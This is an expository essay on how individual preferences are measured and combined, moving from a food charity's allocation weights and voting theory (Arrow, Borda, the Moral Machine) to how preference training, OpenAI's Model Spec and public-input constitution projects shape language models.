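If people voted differently once real money was at stake, the reason would still be unclear. A fast typist who supports equal bonuses in a hypothetical vote but payment per line when her own pay depends on it may have discovered what she really thinks is fair, or she may just want the money. Peng and colleagues also cite work by Andreoni and colleagues suggesting that the same person may switch between favouring equal chances and favouring equal results. Real stakes would not necessarily show which of these the person believes in.

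### Several values in one person

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has one set of weights, even if it is noisy or changing. Flanigan and Si instead assume internal pluralism, meaning that one person judges a system by several priorities that all have authority for her. A driver may want food to reach the neediest people, volunteers to have short trips, and every pantry to get its share. Each priority gives her a complete ranking of the possible rules for distributing food, but she may have no settled way to combine the rankings.

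Their model therefore adds up the evidence for each option separately. Suppose a driver gives nearness and need half the weight each, and faces two questions:

| | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is much nearer, B is much needier | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| A is slightly nearer, need is equal | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A standard model uses only the difference, so it treats the two questions as equally close. In Flanigan and Si's model, a low total means she is indifferent, while a high total with a relatively small difference means she is torn. She might be happy to settle the second question by tossing a coin but appalled to settle the first that way. One of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed gave the kidney to the patient with a dependant over the one who would live longer, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this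 decision."

Flanigan and Si went back to those interviews and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20. Keswani and colleagues had described six participants as unsure. The higher figure doesn't mean that 18 people couldn't decide, since we would expect some hedging from people thinking aloud about cases chosen for their difficulty.

Comparisons can hide a priority completely. Suppose there are two carloads and two pantries, and a driver gives 90% of the weight to equality between the pantries and 10% to helping the one her sister runs. An analyst asks whether the first carload should go to her sister, without saying where the second will go. Sending it there is good for equality if the second carload goes elsewhere, and just as bad if her sister gets both. If the driver gives both possibilities the same importance, these effects cancel out, and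 she says yes because of the 10% weight on helping her sister. The same happens when the analyst asks about the second carload. The analyst concludes that she cares only about her sister's pantry and sends both loads there, which scores 0.1 by her real weights, whereas one load each would have scored 0.95.

A real driver may not treat the two possibilities alike. She might assume that the other carload has gone to the other pantry, and then her answers would show some concern for equality. If she assumes different things on different days, her answers will change even though her values haven't. The Pittsburgh food study partly avoided this problem, because its participants could see how many donations each organisation had received recently. The kidney questions include no information about who received the previous kidneys.

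Forcing people to choose when they are torn also has a drawback, though it may be hard to notice. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the weights learned from such choices lost only 0.5–2.6% of the available value on average, but 17–39% in the worst case. A system could therefore perform well in routine tests and still make a few decisions that the person would strongly reject. In one typical setting, 25 questions with an "undecided" button gave more accurate weights than 100 forced choices. Letting people also say why they were undecided made almost no difference.

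### What an unstable answer means for the parameter

The simplest explanation for a changed answer is noise, which standard models already allow for. If a driver's typical error is 0.1 and two pantries differ by 0.15 in utility, the Thurstone–Mosteller model predicts that she will pick the worse one about 14% of the time, even though her weights never change. That is about the rate on the contested kidney pairs, and the model also predicts that answers will be least stable when the options are close. Noise probably explains most of the changed answers in these two-week studies.

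On this reading, the charity should ask each person more questions, or repeat some, and set *w* at the value that best fits all the answers. Random errors will largely cancel out, and most of those that remain will concern options the person thinks are almost equally good. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that when the options are two patients who need a kidney, the patients do care which of them gets it. Averaging can also misrepresent someone who really holds two views. If a driver wants *w* at 0.8 after a long shift and at 0.4 on her day off, the average is 0.6. The carload from the first example would then always go to pantry B, though she would send it to A half the time.

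If people are instead learning what they think, their early answers are practice, and including them moves *w* towards a view they have abandoned. The charity should then give later answers more weight, keep asking until they settle, and ask again after a year or so. The interviews and the slight drift between sessions give this reading some support, as does the Pittsburgh volunteer who decided, while writing his scoring rule, that an organisation's size shouldn't matter. But later answers may be simpler only because people are tired. The charity could show a driver two of her conflicting answers and ask which she stands by and why. Changes of mind may matter more over longer periods. None of these studies lasted much more than two weeks, whereas the answers behind the lung score were more than five years old when the Board changed the weights.

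People may also have no settled preference until they are asked for one. This can't be true of every choice, since people chose the same patient about 99% of the time in the easy pairs. But someone can be sure that need and nearness both matter without knowing how much of one she would trade for the other. Her answers then depend partly on how the question is asked, as they did for the staff member in Pittsburgh who favoured travel time in comparisons and poverty in written scores. Asking more questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but not a better measure of her preference.

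In that case, the charity should record a range for *w* instead of a single value. If a driver's answers fit any value from 0.5 to 0.6, the carload from the first example still goes to pantry B, because the tipping point is 0.65. The charity needs another way to decide only for pairs with a tipping point between 0.5 and 0.6, perhaps by asking a dispatcher or taking turns. If the software must have one number, someone at the charity has to pick it from the range and take responsibility for it, since the driver never chose it.

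## How are conflicting preferences combined?

Averaging people's weights can send a carload to a different pantry than a vote would, as happened with the three drivers and two pantry directors. A sharper disagreement shows why. Suppose 60 people care only about nearness, so their *w* is 1, and 40 care only about need, so their *w* is 0. The carload can again go to pantry A, which scores 0.8 for nearness and 0.25 for need, or to pantry B, which scores 0.4 for nearness and 1 for need.

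If the 100 people vote on each donation, A wins this one 60 to 40. If the charity averages their weights instead, *w* is 0.6. A then scores 0.58 and B scores 0.64, so the food goes to B.

The results differ because a vote counts only how many people prefer each pantry, while an average also reflects how strongly they prefer it. By their own scoring, the 60 people who prefer A would each lose 0.4 points if the food went to B, or 24 points in total. The 40 who prefer B would each lose 0.75 points if it went to A, or 30 in total. The smaller total loss seems a good reason to choose B, provided that a point means the same to everyone. The average also depends on the charity's scales. If the charity divided poverty rates by 60% instead of 40%, the second total would fall to 20 and A would win on the average, while the vote would stay at 60 to 40.

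### Exaggerating to move the average

Averaging also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose five people set *w*. Four want 0.6 and a driver wants 0.7. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.62, which is below the tipping point of 0.65, so B gets the food. The driver would rather send it to A, and if she claims to want 1, the average rises to 0.68 and A gets it. The other four can retaliate by asking for 0.5, which brings the average back to 0.6, but then all five people have misstated their preferences.

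The charity could use the median, or middle answer, which is 0.6 here whatever the driver says. In general, no one can move the median closer to what they want by giving a false answer. But in the group of 100 the median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the 40 people who care about need had not answered.

Taking the median discourages lying because everyone is choosing a point on a single line. But in the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, every voting rule sometimes rewards a false answer, unless it uses chance or always follows the same person.

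### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting has another difficulty when there are more than two options, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a donor cares only about nearness, a pantry director only about need, and a dispatcher only about how long a pantry has waited for a donation. They rank three new pantries, X, Y and Z:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | X | Y | Z |
| Director | Y | Z | X |
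| Dispatcher | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. So whichever pantry gets the food, two of the three would have preferred the same other pantry.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one might be expected to meet. The rule should accept any rankings people submit. It should always produce a ranking, never a cycle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place that option higher. No single person's preferences should always prevail. And the collective order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more options,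 no rule meets all five conditions.

The theorem doesn't apply to the vote between A and B, since there are only two options. It also causes no problem if people differ only in *w*. As *w* rises, a person's choice between two pantries can switch only once, from the needier to the nearer. So with an odd number of people, the majority agrees on every pair with the person whose *w* is in the middle, and the majority's preferences can't form a cycle. The cycle above was possible only because the example included a third feature.

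Another way out is to give up the independence condition, as the Borda rule does. Its points depend on the whole ranking, so removing losing options can change the winner, as in an example from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). Suppose half of the voters rank five pantries P, Q, R, S, T and the other half rank them S, T, P, Q, R. With one voter of each kind, P gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and S gets 1 + 4 = 5, so P wins. If Q and R, which would have received nothing anyway, are closed that day, P gets only 2 points and S gets 3, so S wins. This could happen in Pittsburgh, where the list of eligible recipients also changed from one donation to the next.

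Arrow's theorem covers only rules that combine rankings, so it doesn't apply to rules that use the strength of people's preferences, such as averaging. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up different people's utilities, and the charity's choice of scale shows why someone might agree with him. But the theorem doesn't prove that such sums are meaningless, or that all voting rules are equally bad.

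### A million models of drivers

The Pittsburgh software is an example of virtual democracy, in which models of people vote on each case in their place. The largest experiment of this kind concerns driverless cars.

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed and asks which deaths they would prefer if the car can either stay on course or swerve. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

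Noothigattu and colleagues used part of these data, 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors, to build a system that can choose among any set of outcomes. They fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each visitor's answers. Because there would be no time to run a million models before a crash, they averaged the models' weights in advance to make one summary model. The system would pick the outcome that this model scores highest. They intended it only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding harm had failed and the law did not determine the choice.

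They proved that, after the averaging, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The summary model ranks outcomes as one person who makes random errors would. If that person prefers one outcome to another, any ranking that places the preferred outcome above the other is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. A voting rule will then never choose the worse outcome over the better one, provided it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of "better", including one based on majority preference.

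But under the theorem, the choice of voting rule is unimportant only because the averaging has already determined the outcome. In the pantry example, the summary model has a *w* of 0.6, so all of these rules pick B, although 60 of the 100 people would choose A.

This choice made little difference on the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the summary model picked the same outcome as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Conflicts like the one between the 60 and the 40 must therefore have been rare, probably because most visitors leaned the same way. Awad and colleagues divided visitors by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and no division produced two groups with opposite preferences.

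The 98.2% doesn't measure how well the system predicts what real people would choose. Each visitor had answered about 14 questions, and each model had 23 features. In simulations with 20 voters and 20 features, the system identified the group's true choice only 75% of the time, even with 30 answers per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this error to cancel out over a million people. That is reasonable for random errors, but a large sample doesn't correct for bias in who visited the site. The 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so a plain average mostly reflects the countries where the site was popular. According to the 2022 paper, such systems must also guard against people who vote more than once, which is hard to do on an open website.

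Even a reliable average doesn't settle whether a preference should count. In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues don't say that governments should defer to the public on this, only that they should expect to have to explain themselves when a car kills a child. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether gender and profession belong in the model.

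### Why the food charity used Borda

In Pittsburgh there were only 23 models and no emergency, so every model could vote on every donation. The choice of voting rule therefore matters again, and the models' errors make that choice harder. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* examines which rules would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true rankings. Kahng (2021) gives the full argument in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*.

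It assumes that each model produces its owner's true ranking with random errors, and that a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. Under this assumption, a model is more likely to swap neighbouring options than options that are far apart in the true ranking.

Suppose 100 people rank 40 pantries. Fifty-five put pantry F first and G second, while 45 put G first and F last, so a majority prefers F to G by 55 to 45. Suppose also that the models of their preferences swap neighbouring options 20% of the time and never swap the top and bottom options. Eleven of the 55 models that should favour F will put G above it, so G wins the virtual vote by 56 to 44. Adding more people doesn't help, because the same share of models will be wrong. Kahng and his colleagues proved that every rule that follows head-to-head majorities has this weakness.

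The Borda rule gives G 3,845 points and F 2,145 if the models are perfect. The 11 swaps move only 11 points from F to G, so the result stays the same. More generally, if two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals quickly became rarer as the gap between the scores widened.

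This is a good reason for a charity with imperfect models to use the Borda rule, but it doesn't show that the rule gives the right answer. In the example, the rule picks G both times although most people prefer F, so its consistency won't reassure someone who thinks the majority should win. The proof also assumes that the models err independently. If all 23 models lack the information that a pantry has no freezer, they will all make the same mistake, and no voting rule can correct it.

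### How a minority loses influence

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging affects a minority. Its hypothetical population has two groups, with identical weights within each group. Real groups are more varied, but the simplification makes it easy to see whose preferences prevail.

They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. With two features, a group that cares only about nearness points along one axis, and a group that cares only about need points along the other, at 90 degrees to it. The average of the arrows, with each group counted by its size, is the collective arrow. Only its direction matters, since doubling every weight changes no decision. Feffer and colleagues also assume that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. Two arrows then disagree about a share of cases equal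 to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. It follows that

minority's share of disputed cases = (angle from majority to average) ÷ (angle from majority to minority)

In the pantry example, the average arrow has 0.6 for nearness and 0.4 for need, which puts it 33.7 degrees from the majority. Dividing by 90 gives 37%, so the 40 people win slightly less than their 40% share of disputed cases. The shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge:

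| Minority's share of people | Groups disagree on 1 case in 6 | Groups disagree on 1 case in 2 | Groups disagree on 5 cases in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

When the majority's and minority's arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel out, and the remainder points mostly in the majority's direction. The minority therefore loses the most influence when it disagrees most with the majority.

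"Tyranny" is still a harsh word for this, as long as people are honest. If the 100 people voted on every donation, the 40 would lose every disputed case. With averaging and *w* at 0.6, they win whenever the gap in need is more than one and a half times the gap in nearness. These tend to be the cases they care about most, so counting cases understates how much averaging helps them.

The word fits better when people answer strategically. Suppose the 40 people report their true weights, 0 for nearness and 1 for need, while the 60 report 0.75 for nearness and −0.67 for need, as if they wanted to keep food away from poor areas. The average weight on need is then 0.6 × (−0.67) + 0.4 × 1, or about zero, so only nearness counts. The 40 can't undo this, because no other answer would pull the average further towards need.

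Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel out the minority in this way. So whenever there is an equilibrium, in which neither group could do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. If the groups are close in size and want nearly opposite things, there is no equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that the members of a group don't have to conspire, because each person only needs to know the sizes of the groups and which way the average points.

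These theorems assume that people calculate perfectly, and they don't show that anyone has actually exaggerated. The charity could also stop the 60 people from exaggerating by accepting only weights from 0 to 1, since they already want a *w* of 1. People with moderate views, like the driver who wanted 0.7, could still exaggerate.

### Remedies and their costs

Under the same assumptions, the 40 people would fare as follows in 100 disputed donations:

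| Rule | Donations decided their way | Can a false answer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each donation | 0 | No |
| Median weight | 0 | No |
| Average weight, honest answers | 37 | Yes |
| Average weight, strategic answers | 0 | Already included |
| Randomly chosen decider each time | About 40 | No |
| Taking turns in proportion to numbers | 40 | Sometimes |

The table omits group quotas because they change who votes, not how the votes are combined. They are useful when a small panel represents a large population. *No Stratification Without Representation* (2019), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, notes that about 15% of random panels drawn for the Irish citizens' assembly without regard to gender would have had at most 45 women and at least 54 men. Reserving seats prevents this, but it may affect how well other groups are represented. Quotas don't protect a minority from being outvoted.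 The 40 people already have 40% of the votes, and they lose every time. If the charity gave them 51%, the other 60 would lose every time instead. Pittsburgh's unequal vote shares raise a milder form of the same problem, since the staff had 46% and no group had a majority.

Choosing the decider at random solves both problems that Feffer and colleagues identify. Each group gets its way, on average, in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying, since an honest answer is best for anyone who is picked. But economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. The luck evens out if the charity draws a new person for each carload, but if it draws one person to set *w* permanently, there is a 60% chance that need will be ignored.

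Random choice can also miss a good compromise. Suppose pantry E scores 0.75 for nearness and 0.9 for need. The 60 people think it almost as good as A, and the 40 think it almost as good as B, but whoever is drawn will pick A or B. A vote wouldn't choose E either, and even the Borda rule would choose A, with 120 points to E's 100. Averaging chooses E, which scores 0.81.

Proportional rules are designed to give the same shares without relying on chance. In a simple version, the nearness group gains 0.6 of a turn and the need group gains 0.4 with each disputed donation. The group with more saved up then decides and uses up one turn. Over five disputed donations, the order is nearness, need, nearness, need, nearness. A group may pretend to agree about a donation it hardly cares about to save its turn for a more important one, though this seems fairly harmless.

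The larger drawback is that two identical cases can get different results because they arise on different days. This is tolerable when allocating bread, but it would be hard to explain to a patient who didn't get a heart because it was the other group's turn. People also don't divide neatly into two groups, so a proportional rule needs either a way to group them or a measure of how well it serves each person, which Baharav and colleagues used with the Pittsburgh data.

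Deliberation is the only one of these remedies that might change what people want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some evidence that discussion can lead people to see the options as lying along one line, such as from cheap to expensive, even if they still disagree about which point is best. If each person likes options less the further they are along that line from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people can't produce cycles. But the median person's favourite then wins, so the 40 people still lose unless they persuade some of the 60.

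Discussion can also add options, which no voting rule can do. The 100 people might notice that the software never considers splitting a carload, and agree to split the ones they argue about most. Feffer and colleagues likewise think that better voting rules won't be enough to reconcile conflicting values, and that people need ways to debate them. Debate takes time and suits small groups better than a million visitors to a website. A charity can't hold a meeting while a van full of food waits, but it could meet once a year to choose the options and the rule, and let the software apply them in between.

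## Whose preferences shape language models?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write from a huge body of text. Its billions of internal numbers mean little to a reader, so nobody can print out each participant's weights the way the Pittsburgh charity can. The parameters that people choose are the written rules and training targets. Preferences reach the model through people paid to compare answers, a document written by the company, and instructions from the businesses and individuals who use the model.

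### Paid comparisons

Preference training starts with a worker reading a request and two possible answers and picking the better one, the same kind of choice the food charity's driver made. The company pools many thousands of these choices and fits a reward model, a second program that scores answers, so that the ones workers preferred tend to score higher. The usual formula is Bradley–Terry, with a neural network in place of a short list of weights. The company then adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

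The workers have less influence than this suggests. The company picks the requests, hires the workers and usually gives them written guidance on what makes a good answer, so a conscientious worker is partly reporting the company's preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the people with a stake in these judgements typically don't make them.

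A company can also replace some of the workers with a model that compares the answers by checking them against written principles. The company then trains on those comparisons. Anthropic developed this method, called constitutional AI.

### The company's document and everyone else's instructions

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers, the businesses that build products on the model, direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

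The five values often conflict, so the order of authority matters more than the list. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from the previous October, sets out five levels:

| Level | Who sets the rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | The business | OpenAI |
| User | The person using the product | The business and OpenAI |
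| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | The business or the user, even by implication |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

Suppose the food charity builds an assistant for its volunteers on one of OpenAI's models and tells it to discuss only deliveries. A driver who asks for help with her tax return won't get it, because the charity's instruction outranks hers. If she asks for directions as a realistic pirate would give them, the assistant may swear, because OpenAI's rule against swearing is only a guideline and her request implicitly overrides it. If the charity asks for help with mass surveillance of its clients, it won't get it, because neither the charity nor the driver can override OpenAI's rule against that.

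The driver may never see the charity's instruction. OpenAI gives businesses this much freedom because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers. That works for someone choosing between two recipe apps, but badly for an employee whose firm picked the assistant or a benefits claimant who has to use the one on the government's website. Brighouse and Fleurbaey thought that in such cases the freedom to leave could not replace a say in the decision.

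Moving a rule to another level changes who controls it, even if the wording stays the same. In the October revision, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects (such as unintended changes an AI agent makes while doing a task) from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports an assessment that it changes little, given what users could already do.

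OpenAI's revised Spec also covers the gap between what people ask for and what they want. GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should not follow instructions word for word if the user would regret the result. It may point out that an angry email is a bad idea, but it should leave the choice to the user and not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, models of the participants voted in their place.

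The Model Spec puts OpenAI first, then the business, then the user, and gives the paid workers no rank. Training determines how far a model follows the Spec, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect it. For example, OpenAI doesn't want its models to tell people what they want to hear, but if the workers tended to pick the more flattering of two answers, training would still push the model towards flattery.

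Anthropic writes a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. The difference matters for public consultation because people can vote on a rule much more easily than on a character. In 2023, when its constitution was still a list of principles, Anthropic tried asking the public to write another one.

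### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

Anthropic ran this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. The organisation's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that written principles let the public understand a model's rules and contribute to them, which is harder with older training methods.

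About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, took part in Anthropic's public input process. They used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, where they could vote on proposed rules or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

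To turn votes into rules, the researchers sorted participants into groups who voted alike and looked for statements that every group supported. The measure they used multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other 300:

| | Group of 700 agrees | Group of 300 agrees | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 80% | 75% | 78.5% | 0.60 |
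| Statement 2 | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.38 |

The two statements are equally popular, but the second does much worse because most of the smaller group rejects it. This protects minorities better than a simple majority does. The researchers then removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and reworded the results as instructions for comparing answers. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that this produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own list. About half of the ideas overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

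A drawback of the method is that it filters out trade-offs. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the groups to be included in the constitution. In the pantry example, this would be like establishing that the public thinks nearness and need both matter, but leaving out the question of what *w* should be.

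In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. The study shows that a company can train a competent model on rules from the public, but not how much of the improvement came from asking the public, since a different 1,000 people or different editors might have produced a list with other effects.

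Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude rather than adopting the public's. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. There appears to be no record of it adopting any others, although about half of the public's ideas were already in Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's survey

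OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked people about answers instead of rules. The participants were about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

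To compare these rankings with the Spec, which participants had not reviewed, the researchers had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that its choice of requests shaped the feedback.

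It used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the responses of a million people.

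OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals but never took the final versions back to the participants. The company says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that nobody but OpenAI can override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists some of the results. One change that OpenAI adopted clarified the Spec's policy on political writing more than it altered it. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of topic, politician or party.

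OpenAI did not adopt two requests for more substantial changes. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which the company refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change, saying it needed more research and better safeguards.

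The refusal on political content is defensible. A participant who judges one tailored leaflet can't see how ten million would affect an election, just as Boston's parents couldn't see the timetable behind the goals. But OpenAI could have described that risk to the participants and asked again, and the survey gave them no chance to weigh one principle against another.

### What pooling loses

Both companies had to make one model, or one document, out of answers from people who disagreed. Preference training does the same with its workers, and the arithmetic shows what disappears. Suppose 100 workers compare answers A and B to the same request. Sixty always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. The reward model needs a gap in scores, *d*, that gives A a 60% chance of winning:

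1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) = 0.6, so *d* = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A reward model learns the same gap between answers A and B whether 60 of 100 people always prefer A and 40 always prefer B, or all 100 waver and pick A six times in ten. The pooled data don't show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. If they disagree, a language model trained only to maximize its score gives everyone A, and the 40 never get the answer they prefer. A company that knew each person's preference could have given all 100 the answer they wanted.

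For many requests, a language model can follow the preferences of the person using it. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to each person, and nobody is harmed if one user gets bullet points and another doesn't. Personalisation doesn't settle whose preferences to follow when an answer affects other people, as with political persuasion.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, quantify this using the same OpenAI survey. Besides ranking answers, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After the researchers removed unusable criteria, each request had 15.4 on average, many in conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.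 The researchers also made a short version, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request, which left out both of these. They say it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

To test the criteria, 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, ranked three answers to each of up to 20 requests: the one the original crowd had liked best and two rewritten versions of it. The researchers scored each answer by how well it met the criteria. When they compared two answers, the one with the higher score also ranked higher in the crowd's average about 75% of the time. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A score that represents the crowd fairly well can therefore still be a poor guide to what an individual user prefers.

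The short version matched the crowd as well as the full one did, at 76% against 75%. By that measure, the other eleven or so criteria would seem worthless, although some people cared about them a great deal. The test may also understate what the short version loses, because two of the three answers were rewrites of the third, so all three may have differed little on the points that divide people.

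*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also finds that the way companies collect comparisons can hide disagreement. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If both answers in a pair take the same side, a worker who holds the opposite view has no way to show it. The researchers instead prompted the model for answers that differ from one another, which greatly improved how well training methods learned people's differing preferences. They used this method to collect and publish 233,319 comparisons. A company that pools such comparisons into one score will still lose the disagreement they record.

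OpenAI has since invited comments from anyone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI wants to hear from people who would have weighed the new Spec's values differently. People can now respond to the document itself, which the survey did not allow. However, most replies will come from people who already follow AI closely, so the replies can't show how common a view is.

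### An AI system as a voting rule

Bachmann and colleagues propose a way to check whether such input has any effect. They treat the finished system as a voting rule, whose candidates are all the answers it could give. In their notation,

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

where *X* is the user's request, each *P* is one stakeholder's stated preferences about the answers, and *Y* is the answer the system gives.

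Their example is a chatbot that helps secondary-school students choose a university course. Of its ten stakeholders, the educational authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, and parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements. The other eight are educational institutions that each want their own agenda to feature prominently. When a student asks what she can study if she likes playing and thinking about video games, the chatbot lists the country's top three computer science degrees.

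Voting theory supplies tests for that answer. Under unanimity, the chatbot should not give an answer if all ten stakeholders prefer another one it could have given. Under participation, stating a preference should never leave a stakeholder worse off than keeping quiet. Participation can fail if the system uses what it learns for some other purpose. For example, a chatbot that earns a fee for each applicant it sends to an expensive college could learn that parents look for scholarships, then mention the college's one small scholarship every time.

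No one can prove that a language model always passes such tests, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting failures. A tester could ask the chatbot 100 student questions twice, with and without the parents' statement. If the parents would prefer the answer given without it in 10 cases, participation fails 10% of the time. A simpler check compares the chatbot's answer with the one it gives when it ignores all the stakeholders. If the stakeholders prefer the answer that ignores them, consulting them has made things worse.

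Other failures show up only across many answers. One answer has room for three degrees, so leaving out a small specialist university once doesn't prove a failure. But the university has a legitimate complaint if the chatbot leaves it out of hundreds of answers to which the university's courses are relevant.

The framework is useful because it makes "the public had input" a testable claim. It is still only a proposal, and Bachmann and colleagues report no trial. It also depends on knowing which of two answers each stakeholder would prefer. The researchers expect to infer these preferences with reward models or constitutional methods, so errors in those methods would affect the tests.

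The tests can also conflict with common sense about whose preferences should count. Eight of the ten stakeholders are institutions with something to sell. If all eight prefer an answer full of promotional material to one that explains admission requirements, the promotional answer wins a majority test by eight to two. A test of whether all stakeholders are treated equally doesn't help, and a chatbot that ignores everyone passes it perfectly. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some stakeholders may deserve more weight, and suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide how much.

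Bachmann and colleagues deliberately leave the company that runs the chatbot off their list of stakeholders, because it decides what *f* is. Students are not on the list either, although the paper defines stakeholders as everyone affected. A student supplies the question, *X*, but has no *P* with which to ask the chatbot to tell her which universities would be a waste of her money.

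## When is asking for preferences not enough?

The students who use that chatbot can't state a preference about how it works. Families in San Francisco, by contrast, rank the schools they want, and since 2011 the city's school district has assigned elementary school places with an algorithm that tries to satisfy those rankings. In 2018 the district's board voted to replace the system. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use the system to argue that collecting and combining people's preferences doesn't give them enough of a say.

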